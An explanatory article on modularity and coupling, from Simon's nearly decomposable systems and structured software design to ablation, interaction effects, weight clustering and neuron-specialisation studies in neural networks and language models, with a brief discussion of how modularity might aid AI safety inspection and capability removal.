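# Modularity and coupling in neural networks and agent systems

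## What modularity and coupling mean

A system is modular to the extent that someone can understand one part on its own, and change or remove it without much effect on the rest. A module is a set of parts that depend on one another more than on the rest of the system, and coupling is the degree to which the behaviour of one part depends on another. Engineers design modules into cars and computer programs. An artificial neural network gets its organisation from training, so researchers have to measure whether it has modules. In systems built from several cooperating language models, a designer sets the boundaries between the models, but the text the models exchange can create dependence the designer did not plan.

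### Rooms, cubicles and weak links

The ideas are older than either kind of system. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, compared cells, firms, molecules and other complex systems, and found that many consist of subsystems with strong links inside them and weak links between them. He called such systems nearly decomposable. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that barely insulate. Each cubicle starts at its own temperature. After a few hours, temperatures have evened out within each room but still differ between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

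The same facts fit in a table with one row and one column per cubicle, where the entry r(i,j) is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. The entry is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. If the cubicles are sorted by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Each subsystem, here a room, therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building once each room has settled.

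Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, since a stricter ε admits fewer systems. Simon also gave a reason to expect it in nature, which he illustrated with two watchmakers. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses little when interrupted, while the other must assemble a thousand parts in a single run and loses all the work on that watch. If the chance of interruption is one per cent each time a part is added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. But Simon also noted that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, so the world may look hierarchical because we overlook the rest of it. Anyone who searches a neural network for modules could likewise find the modular part and mistake it for the whole network.

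### Modules in software

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints the results in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each processing step (input, rotation, sorting, and output). In the other design, each module hides one decision that is likely to change. For example, only one module contains the details of how lines are stored in memory, and the others must go through it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. The set of requests it accepts is its interface, the defined channel through which parts exchange information. If the storage format changes, the programmer must revise every module in the conventional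 design but only one in the other.

Parnas added that the two designs could produce the same running program. The division into modules exists in the documents people use to understand and change the program, and may be absent from the code the machine runs. A trained network comes only in its running form, with no design document to consult.

Larry Constantine supplied the vocabulary for comparing designs. In *Structured design*, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) defined coupling as the strength of association created by a connection between two modules. Coupling is weakest when one module passes data to another, stronger when it passes a switch that steers the other's execution, and strongest when it rewrites the other's code. Cohesion is how closely the elements inside one module belong together, and it ranges from coincidental grouping to service of a single function. Stevens and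 colleagues were especially wary of data areas that many modules share, because such an area couples each of those modules to every other, even when their jobs are unrelated. If M modules share N items, an error can travel along N × M × (M − 1) paths, which comes to 150 for three modules and 25 variables.

In *Structured Design*, Yourdon and Constantine (1979) expressed coupling as the probability that a programmer working on one module will have to take another into account. They also thought it nearly impossible to simplify an existing program much by dividing it into modules. They based this judgement on experience with code, but it is discouraging for neural networks, which researchers can usually divide into modules only after training.

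### Inside a network, and around it

A neural network is a large calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. This process does not build the network from finished subassemblies, so Simon's watchmakers give only weak grounds for expecting modules here.

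A language model is a network whose basic training is predicting the next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer can read. The residual stream looks uncomfortably like the shared data area of the 1970s, although a given head may draw on only a small part of the stream.

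Researchers use ablation to find out what depends on a part of a network. They set the part's output to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average, and record how much worse the network performs.

Agent systems have larger parts, such as whole models. An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory, plans or other agents to work with. One model may write a plan, another may carry it out with a web browser, and a third may check the result. Their interfaces are the messages and files they share. Ablation here means removing an agent or closing a communication channel.

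### Structure and function

Structural modularity is separation in the connections, such as strong weights within groups of neurons and weak weights between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity this way, by whether a network's connections divide it into subnetworks, and graph scores can measure this. Functional modularity is separation of roles, so that disabling a part harms one task or domain and spares others. Neuroscientists ask for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

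Neither structural nor functional modularity guarantees the other. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested the link in a hand-built example where the experimenters could set the degree of structural separation. Three measures of specialisation rose with structural separation. But only very sparse connections between the subnetworks ensured functional separation, and a network with moderately high structural modularity could show almost no functional separation. Clusters in the weights are therefore a reason to look for separate roles, but they don't prove that those roles exist.

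Conversely, a network's functions can be separable even when its individual neurons each serve several of them. Suppose two neurons have activations n1 and n2, and the network represents one quantity as n1 + n2 and another as n1 − n2. Both quantities can be recovered exactly, but removing either neuron corrupts both. Removing one quantity while preserving the other requires removing a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this arrangement in small recurrent networks (networks that feed their state back into themselves) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They scored how selectively an ablation harmed one of two tasks that share no computation, with damage to the other task lowering the score. In networks with one type of activation curve, removing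 sets of neurons scored 0.00, while removing chosen combinations of neurons scored 0.47. With a different activation curve, removing sets of neurons reached 0.59, so how well neurons separate the tasks also depends on a fairly minor design choice.

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes it harder to remove one feature without affecting others. Two neurons have room for two feature directions at right angles. A third feature must overlap with at least one of the others, so deleting it also removes part of any feature it overlaps with. Saha and colleagues rightly distinguish superposition from functional modularity, since whole computations can still be separable when features share neurons.

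Information can also be readable without being removable for a simpler reason. If a small classifier trained on a network's activations can recover, say, the grammar of a sentence, then the information is present, but the network may never use it or may hold a second copy elsewhere. Saha and colleagues used ablation to check the recurrent networks. For large vision and language models, they relied mainly on retrieval, testing whether items close together in a chosen subspace share a style or a meaning. Retrieval results are good evidence that the information is laid out in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that it can be removed.

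### The interaction effect

Removing parts one at a time can mislead. Let D(A) be the rise in loss when part A is removed, and D(A and B) the rise when both A and B are. The interaction effect is

I(A,B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B).

If the interaction I is zero, the damage from removing both parts equals the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Suppose removing A does 0.1 units of damage, removing B does 0.1, and removing both does 1.5. Then I = 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +1.3. Each part backs up the other, and someone who tested them one at a time would have dismissed both as unimportant. If each removal does 1 unit of damage and removing both also does 1, then I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Both parts lie on the same path, so removing either one breaks it, and removing the other does no further damage.

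Researchers found backups of the first sort early. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small classifier of handwritten digits in which removing two neurons together caused errors on more than half the digits of one class. The network still classified those digits correctly when it lost either neuron alone. The best-known case in a language model is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. Researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections claimed to carry it out. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that contribute most to supplying the name. The model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because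 eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Gong and colleagues also proved that any score computed from single parts of the intact network can be identical for a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part.

The same circuit contains serial dependence. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction between two heads in each of 36 pairs. One head in each pair uses information about the repeated name, and the other is an upstream head that helps provide it. All 36 interactions were negative.

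A negative value can have causes other than a single path. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a network trained on cell biology, treats joint damage smaller than the sum of the separate damages as a sign that the parts do overlapping work. A ceiling on the loss can also make the value negative. If removing either part alone reduces the model to guessing, removing both cannot make it much worse, even if the parts are unrelated. Some interactions may be little more than noise. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) applied the formula to 184 pairs of important neurons in one language model and 43 in another, and found no coherent pattern that would improve on adding up the single effects.

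Coupling can also involve more than two parts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the 26 heads of the name circuit, the model's margin fell by 4.75, but when they disabled all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is disabled.

These values depend on the inputs, the loss and the method of ablation as well as the network, so an interaction effect means little unless all three are reported with it. Disabling a part that handles repeated names does no damage on text without repeated names, and neither does disabling its backup, so the choice of inputs can create or erase an interaction. The method of ablation matters as much. Setting a part's activation to zero may give later layers an input they never received in training, and some of the damage then comes from that unfamiliar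 input. Many researchers instead paste in the part's activation from a second prompt, a method called activation patching, but the result then depends on that prompt. If the second prompt only swaps the two names, one name is still repeated, and the heads that help detect repetition hardly change. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that four such heads dropped out of the top 26 with this kind of prompt, while one of the four ranked second when the second prompt contained no repeated name. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching with zeroing on the same parts of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found clearly different effects in all five cases.

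### What modularity might do for safety

People concerned about AI safety hope for three benefits from modular systems, and one argument for building advanced AI out of many narrow services relies partly on them. Inspectors could examine one part at a time and trust that their findings still held when the parts ran together. Developers could remove a dangerous capability without damaging useful ones and without a backup component restoring it. A fault or an attacker's instruction that entered one part would stay there, because few channels lead out and each carries only the information it must.

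## Finding clusters in a network's weights

Getting these benefits from an ordinary neural network requires first finding modules in it. The weights are the easiest place to look, because searching them doesn't require data or running the network. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers did this with methods from network science, mostly on small image classifiers. They found clusters in many networks, but the clusters were a poor indication of what the parts of a network do. A 2025 attempt to train clusters into networks, including language models, had the same problem.

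### From network to graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated a trained network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Each input, neuron and output is a point. The link between two neurons in neighbouring layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them, so a strong negative weight counts as much as a strong positive one. The graph leaves out the data, the activations and the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their sums. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each point is a channel, the output of one filter over the whole image. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights that connect them.

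The next step is to divide the neurons into k clusters with little weight between them. Trying every division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer. As in Simon's building, if heat flows faster along stronger links, the temperature patterns that fade most slowly are nearly even within each cluster and differ between clusters. Spectral clustering computes the k slowest patterns, which are the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, where A is the matrix of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. Each neuron has one temperature in each pattern, which gives it k coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

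### Two scores for a division

Normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division separates the clusters. The volume of a cluster is the sum of all link weight attached to its neurons, so a link inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. For every cluster, divide the weight of the links that leave it by its volume, then add up the results:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the cluster ÷ volume of the cluster).

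A low n-cut means that most weight stays inside clusters. The other common score is Newman's Q, which the network scientists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used a version for weighted links:

Q = Σ [share of all link weight inside the cluster − (cluster's share of total volume)²].

The squared term is the share we would expect inside the cluster if links joined neurons at random but each neuron kept its total link weight.

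If two clusters each have internal weight 10 and the links between them have total weight 2, each cluster has a volume of 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, so the n-cut is 2/22 + 2/22, or about 0.18. The total link weight is also 22, of which 20 lies inside clusters, and each cluster has half the total volume. Q is therefore 20/22 − (½)² − (½)², or about 0.41. With two equal clusters, Q cannot exceed 0.5.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, k, gives the average share of a cluster's volume that leaves it, here about 9 per cent. When all clusters have equal volume, Q equals 1 − n-cut/k − 1/k, so for a fixed k each score determines the other. The n-cut can't be used to choose k, because putting the whole network in one cluster gives an n-cut of zero, the best possible value. The researcher therefore has to choose k beforehand. An algorithm can choose k by maximising Q, because a single cluster gives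 a Q of zero, which is a poor score.

Filan and colleagues used twelve clusters. If they had assigned neurons to twelve equal clusters at random, about eleven twelfths of the weight would connect different clusters, and the n-cut would be about 11. Some of their checks with four, seven and ten clusters gave similar results, but with two clusters none of the networks beat its control.

### Shuffled weights and rescaled neurons

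A raw n-cut is hard to interpret because a clustering algorithm can exploit any unevenness in the weights. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network's n-cut with those of fifty copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling rearranges the weights but preserves their values, including the number of zeros. If the original had a lower n-cut than all fifty copies, its arrangement of weights was more clusterable than chance would explain.

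Another problem is that rescaling a neuron can change which cluster it seems to belong to, even when the network's function stays the same. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. In such a network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph but not the function. Suppose a neuron has an incoming link of weight 1 from cluster A and an outgoing link of weight 1 to cluster B. After the rescaling, the links have weights 10 and 0.1. The neuron now appears to belong firmly to A, since separating it from B cuts only the link of weight 0.1. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of this study, points out that multiplying every weight in the network by the same number has no such effect.

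Filan and colleagues corrected for this only when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training would otherwise have lowered the n-cut by rescaling neurons. After each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias added up to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. Shuffling doesn't solve the problem for ordinary networks, because it also scrambles any differences in scale between neurons. Part of an ordinary network's advantage over its shuffles could therefore come from scale alone, although there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce scale differences that lower the n-cut.

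### Which networks beat their shuffles

Most of the experiments used five networks per setting. In many, training ended with pruning, which deleted 90% of the weights. Some networks also had dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The table shows selected results. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks.

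| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
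| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Trained by others | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Trained by others | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

Dividing by twelve gives the average share of a cluster's volume that leaves the cluster. This share was about 70 per cent in the fully connected networks with dropout and pruning, against 77 per cent in the shuffles and roughly 86 per cent in untrained networks. The difference is real, but the clusters are far from isolated, and the 2020 forerunner described its own networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

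Each of the six ImageNet networks had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, but ResNet-50's n-cut was only 1.4 per cent below the shuffled average. Even a statistically significant difference can be too small to help someone who wants to study one cluster alone.

The very low scores of some shuffles suggest that the measure can be misleading. The L1 penalty probably left a few sizeable weights, which shuffling then scattered into small, isolated groups that add almost nothing to the n-cut. Some trained networks with a related penalty also had such groups, and their n-cuts were close to zero. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the score rose, because they thought the near-zero score misrepresented most of the network.

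Learning seems to produce at least some of the clustering. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the random set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form where parts of a network compute different things independently. They trained networks on images containing two digits side by side. Some networks had to name the digit, which was always the same on both sides. Others saw unrelated digits and had to give the last digit of their sum, a task that favours processing each half separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles on the addition task but only 0.11 below on the naming task. With pictures of clothing instead of digits,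 the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. Another experiment mixed images of digits with images of vertical lines. If separate regions had handled the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone, but it was between the two. Independent computation may cause some clustering, but it clearly doesn't explain all of it.

Among the fully connected networks, the largest gap in n-cut between trained and shuffled networks came from changing the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained and pruned as usual. On MNIST the n-cut fell to 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled networks, with no loss of accuracy. Since the tags were random, a network can evidently solve a task with clusters that don't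 reflect the task's structure. The same change had much less effect in convolutional networks.

### Do the clusters have separate roles?

Ablation can test whether a cluster has its own role. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of image classifiers by their weights and, separately, by correlations between their activations. They split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

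They called a group important if disabling it lowered accuracy more than disabling random sets of neurons did. They called it coherent if its neurons seemed to share a function. One of several tests for coherence was the range of damage across classes when the group was disabled. The range is wide if, for example, the network can no longer recognize trucks but still recognizes cats. They also constructed an image to excite the whole group as much as possible and recorded how strongly the group responded.

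Unusually many of the groups found by clustering ranked near the top for importance, but the average group was often no more important than a random set. Hod and colleagues compared the averages on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference. Groups found by clustering the whole network by its weights scored 1.21 in VGG-16 on ImageNet, but only 0.68 in a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

The results for coherence were mixed. A single constructed image often excited a cluster's neurons more strongly than a random set, with scores up to 1.38. But disabling a cluster typically caused damage that varied less across classes than the damage from disabling random neurons, with scores below 1 in all twenty combinations of network and clustering method. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the clusters specialized in particular classes. They may still specialize in visual features that many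 classes share, which would fit the results with constructed images.

Hod and colleagues disabled one group at a time, so they would have underestimated the importance of any group whose function another part of the network could take over. Their tests cannot identify what a group does, so they presented the tests as a way to screen for groups worth studying.

Lange and colleagues asked what it means for two neurons to have the same function. They trained 270 small digit classifiers, discarded 21 that performed badly, and grouped the neurons in each hidden layer by similarity, choosing the groups that maximised Q. Four of their eight similarity measures were upstream measures, based on how neurons respond to inputs. The other four were downstream measures, based on how neurons affect the output or the loss. One downstream measure is the second derivative of the loss with respect to two neurons'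 activations, which is the interaction effect when both neurons are changed slightly instead of removed.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two groups agreed little with each other. This disagreement already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. It matters when removing a capability, because neurons that respond to the same inputs may not affect the same output when removed.

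Dropout raised Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed. They concluded that dropout turns the neurons within a cluster into near-copies of one another, and suggested that this might explain why dropout also helped in Filan and colleagues' experiments. A high Q can therefore reflect duplicate neurons, which make a single ablation misleading because they act as backups.

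The hand-built experiment mentioned earlier puts figures on how much structural separation it takes to produce separate roles. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two subnetworks of 100 neurons and showed each one a different digit. The whole network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even alike. Each subnetwork could therefore specialise in its own digit and pass on only whether it was odd. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible links in each direction that were present, from a single link up to all of them. In this design

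Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 when all links are present to almost 0.5 when there is only one in each direction.

They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see which digit a subnetwork could identify through a bottleneck of five neurons, checked how similar a subnetwork's activity stayed when only the other digit changed, and located the 5 per cent of weights that best recognised a given digit. By the first two measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-links present. By the third, it rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, a network could have almost no specialisation.

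The two clusters in the worked example have a Q of 0.41 and look well separated, but in this experiment that level would have been too low for two of the three measures. Béna and Goodman noted that the threshold may be so strict because a single bit is enough to solve the task, and that bit can pass through very few links. The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a language model.

### Training a network to have clusters

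If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, a developer can try to impose strong ones. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did this with a measure that training can improve directly. Take one weight matrix, which holds all the weights between two sets of neurons, and assign the neurons on both sides to k clusters. Clusterability is then

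C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

C is 1 when no weight connects different clusters, and about 1/k when the weights are unrelated to the clusters. Because the weights are squared, large weights between clusters lower C disproportionately.

Ordinary networks scored poorly. A network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, just below the four-cluster chance level of 0.25.

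Golechha and colleagues then rewarded clusterability during training. In effect, they minimised

prediction loss − λ × (sum of C over the chosen matrices),

where λ sets how much clusterability counts. The paper gives λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another, but reports stable results across a range of values. They used four clusters and simply cut each layer into equal consecutive blocks, because a more careful initial clustering brought no lasting gain. As with Filan and colleagues' random tags, the task had no say in where the boundaries went.

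Training with the clusterability loss made every component of a one-layer transformer fully clusterable while the model learned to add numbers modulo 113. Pythia-70m's clusterability score, C, rose from 0.24 to 0.966 with four clusters after two passes through the fine-tuning data. But C is calculated from squared weights, which makes the clusters look more separate than they are. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the weights in a matrix run between clusters. If these all have one size and the weights within clusters all have another, a C of 0.966 still leaves about a quarter of the total absolute weight between clusters. By the standard of Béna and Goodman's experiment, that may be far too much for the clusters to have separate roles.

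The main benefit of clustering was smaller circuits. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that did not contribute to recognising it and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in an ordinary network had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average than those in the clustered network, so clustering made circuits roughly 38 per cent smaller. Losing the penalised connections cannot explain this reduction, because they make up at most about 1 per cent of the network's parameters. The paper counts 1,024 of them among 271,424 parameters, but dividing a layer with 64 neurons on each side into four equal blocks would leave 3,072 connections between blocks. Golechha and colleagues found similar reductions on MNIST, but the procedure required too much computation to run on their language models.

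Golechha and colleagues also argued from geometry that a clustered layer has room for fewer features. By their rough formula, 64 neurons can hold on the order of e⁶⁴ nearly perpendicular directions, while four separate blocks of 16 can hold only about 4e¹⁶. A smaller space should be easier to search for features, but it also limits what the network can represent. This argument is about capacity, and they did not measure whether superposition declined.

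The clusters did not specialise any more than arbitrary blocks of neurons did. Golechha and colleagues disabled three of the four clusters to test whether the remaining one was sufficient for recognising a class, and disabled one cluster alone to test whether it was necessary. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships almost unaided. But arbitrary blocks in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so the specialisation cannot be attributed to the clusterability loss.

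Specialisation was hard to find in the language models. Golechha and colleagues trained Gemma-1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, on chemistry questions from several categories. No cluster specialised in a category, with or without the clusterability loss, and the clustered model performed worse. A developer who disabled one of these clusters to remove dangerous chemistry knowledge would have no reason to expect the model to keep its useful chemistry knowledge.

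The clustered version of GPT-2 small made errors on 80 per cent of the samples when only one cluster in a layer was left on, a much higher rate than the ordinary version with only an arbitrary block left on. The clusters could therefore do little alone, even though few strong weights connected them. Another GPT-2 test counted how many clusters could each answer a sample alone, but the paper gives opposite interpretations of the results in its main text and an appendix, so the test is not evidence for or against the clusters' independence.

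Golechha and colleagues suspect they divided the networks at the wrong level of detail. The attention heads may also matter, because in GPT-2 and Pythia the team clustered only the matrices in the blocks of neurons. The heads could still mix information from all the clusters between one block and the next. Other researchers have looked for specialisation in individual neurons of language models, or have trained models with few connections throughout.

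## Looking for specialised neurons and experts in language models

Clusters in the weights were a poor guide to neurons' roles, so other researchers start from the roles. They choose a task or a subject, find the neurons that matter most for it or respond most to it, and disable those neurons to see what else gets worse. Two studies from August 2026 did this with language models and reached conclusions that look incompatible. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports separate neurons for different languages and for computer code, but none for academic subjects. Both teams examined only the blocks of neurons, not the attention heads.

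### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains based on four networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as the choice between "is" and "are". Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

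Each item is a pair of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A task counted for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Activation patching could show which neurons a model uses to tell the two prompts apart. But it tests one neuron at a time, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each. Attribution patching estimates the result for all of them at once. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation at the last position before the answer. They then take the model's margin, which is its score for "101" minus its score for "102", and compute the margin's gradient for each neuron. The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly, and a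 single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron. The estimate is

attribution = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so restoring the first activation should raise the margin by about 0.6. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer depends on its response. The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly with the activation, which may be wrong for large changes, so Han and colleagues checked the selected neurons by ablation.

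### Separate neurons for four kinds of task

For each task, they summed the scores over all pairs and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They defined the overlap of two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

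For two sets of 2,000 neurons, these percentages correspond to about 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random sets would share about two. So even tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons, while tasks in different domains share far more than expected by chance, partly because the important neurons are concentrated in the same layers. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps still sorted the tasks into four groups that nearly matched the domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

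In the ablation test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model worked on another task, giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
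|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average to about 19 points. The separation is clearest for language. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of damage was not statistically significant.

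The method of ablation matters even more. Copying in an activation from the other prompt removes information but also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also set the same neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba. Averaged over the four domains, the damage within a domain fell from 18 points to 5, and the damage elsewhere was below 1 point. The damage was still selective, but the model kept most of each capability.

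Disturbing more neurons removes more of the capability and also does more harm elsewhere. Replacing the activations of the top 5 per cent of neurons in the same model lowered accuracy by 43 points within the domain and by 17 points in other domains. A developer who wants to delete a capability needs a large drop within the domain and a small one elsewhere, and no threshold tested gave both.

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, which could produce overlap by itself. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. The model got both prompts right in 77 per cent of the language pairs but in fewer than 10 per cent of pairs in each reasoning domain, mostly because it gave the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap within domains was 2.67 times its overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the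 ratio in GPT-2 small fell to 1.57, which was only borderline significant.

They concluded that the separation depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. The comparison is good evidence that the datasets alone don't create the pattern, but GPT-2 small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. If a model barely distinguishes the prompts in a pair, its attribution scores contain little information about how it does the task.

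As a second, more direct check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by text similarity, using four different measures. The best measure's grouping had an agreement score of 0.39 with the four domains, half the score for neurons. Neuron overlap was still higher within domains after a statistical correction for text similarity.

### Shares of activity

Armstrong and colleagues began with how active neurons are. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly the number of parameters, in billions, that their names indicate. For each neuron they measured M, the average size of its activation, in each of four domains. The neuron's selectivity for domain d is its share of the total:

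share(d) = M(d) / [M(1) + M(2) + M(3) + M(4)].

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25 per cent in each. One with average activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a share of 60 per cent in the first domain. They counted a neuron as strongly selective if its largest share was above 60 per cent.

They first used exam questions from four groups of academic subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed the 60 per cent threshold. In each model, the largest share was at most 38.8 per cent for 99 per cent of neurons. They then used English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code as the domains, and between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed that threshold.

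The models did represent the academic subjects. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, identified the subject group of a question more than 85 per cent of the time.

For the ablation test, Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, then set to zero the 2 per cent with the highest share for a domain. They measured the damage and subtracted the damage caused by disabling a random set of the same size. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each disabled set and a column for each domain tested. If the domains have separate neurons, the entries on the diagonal are large and the rest are close to zero.

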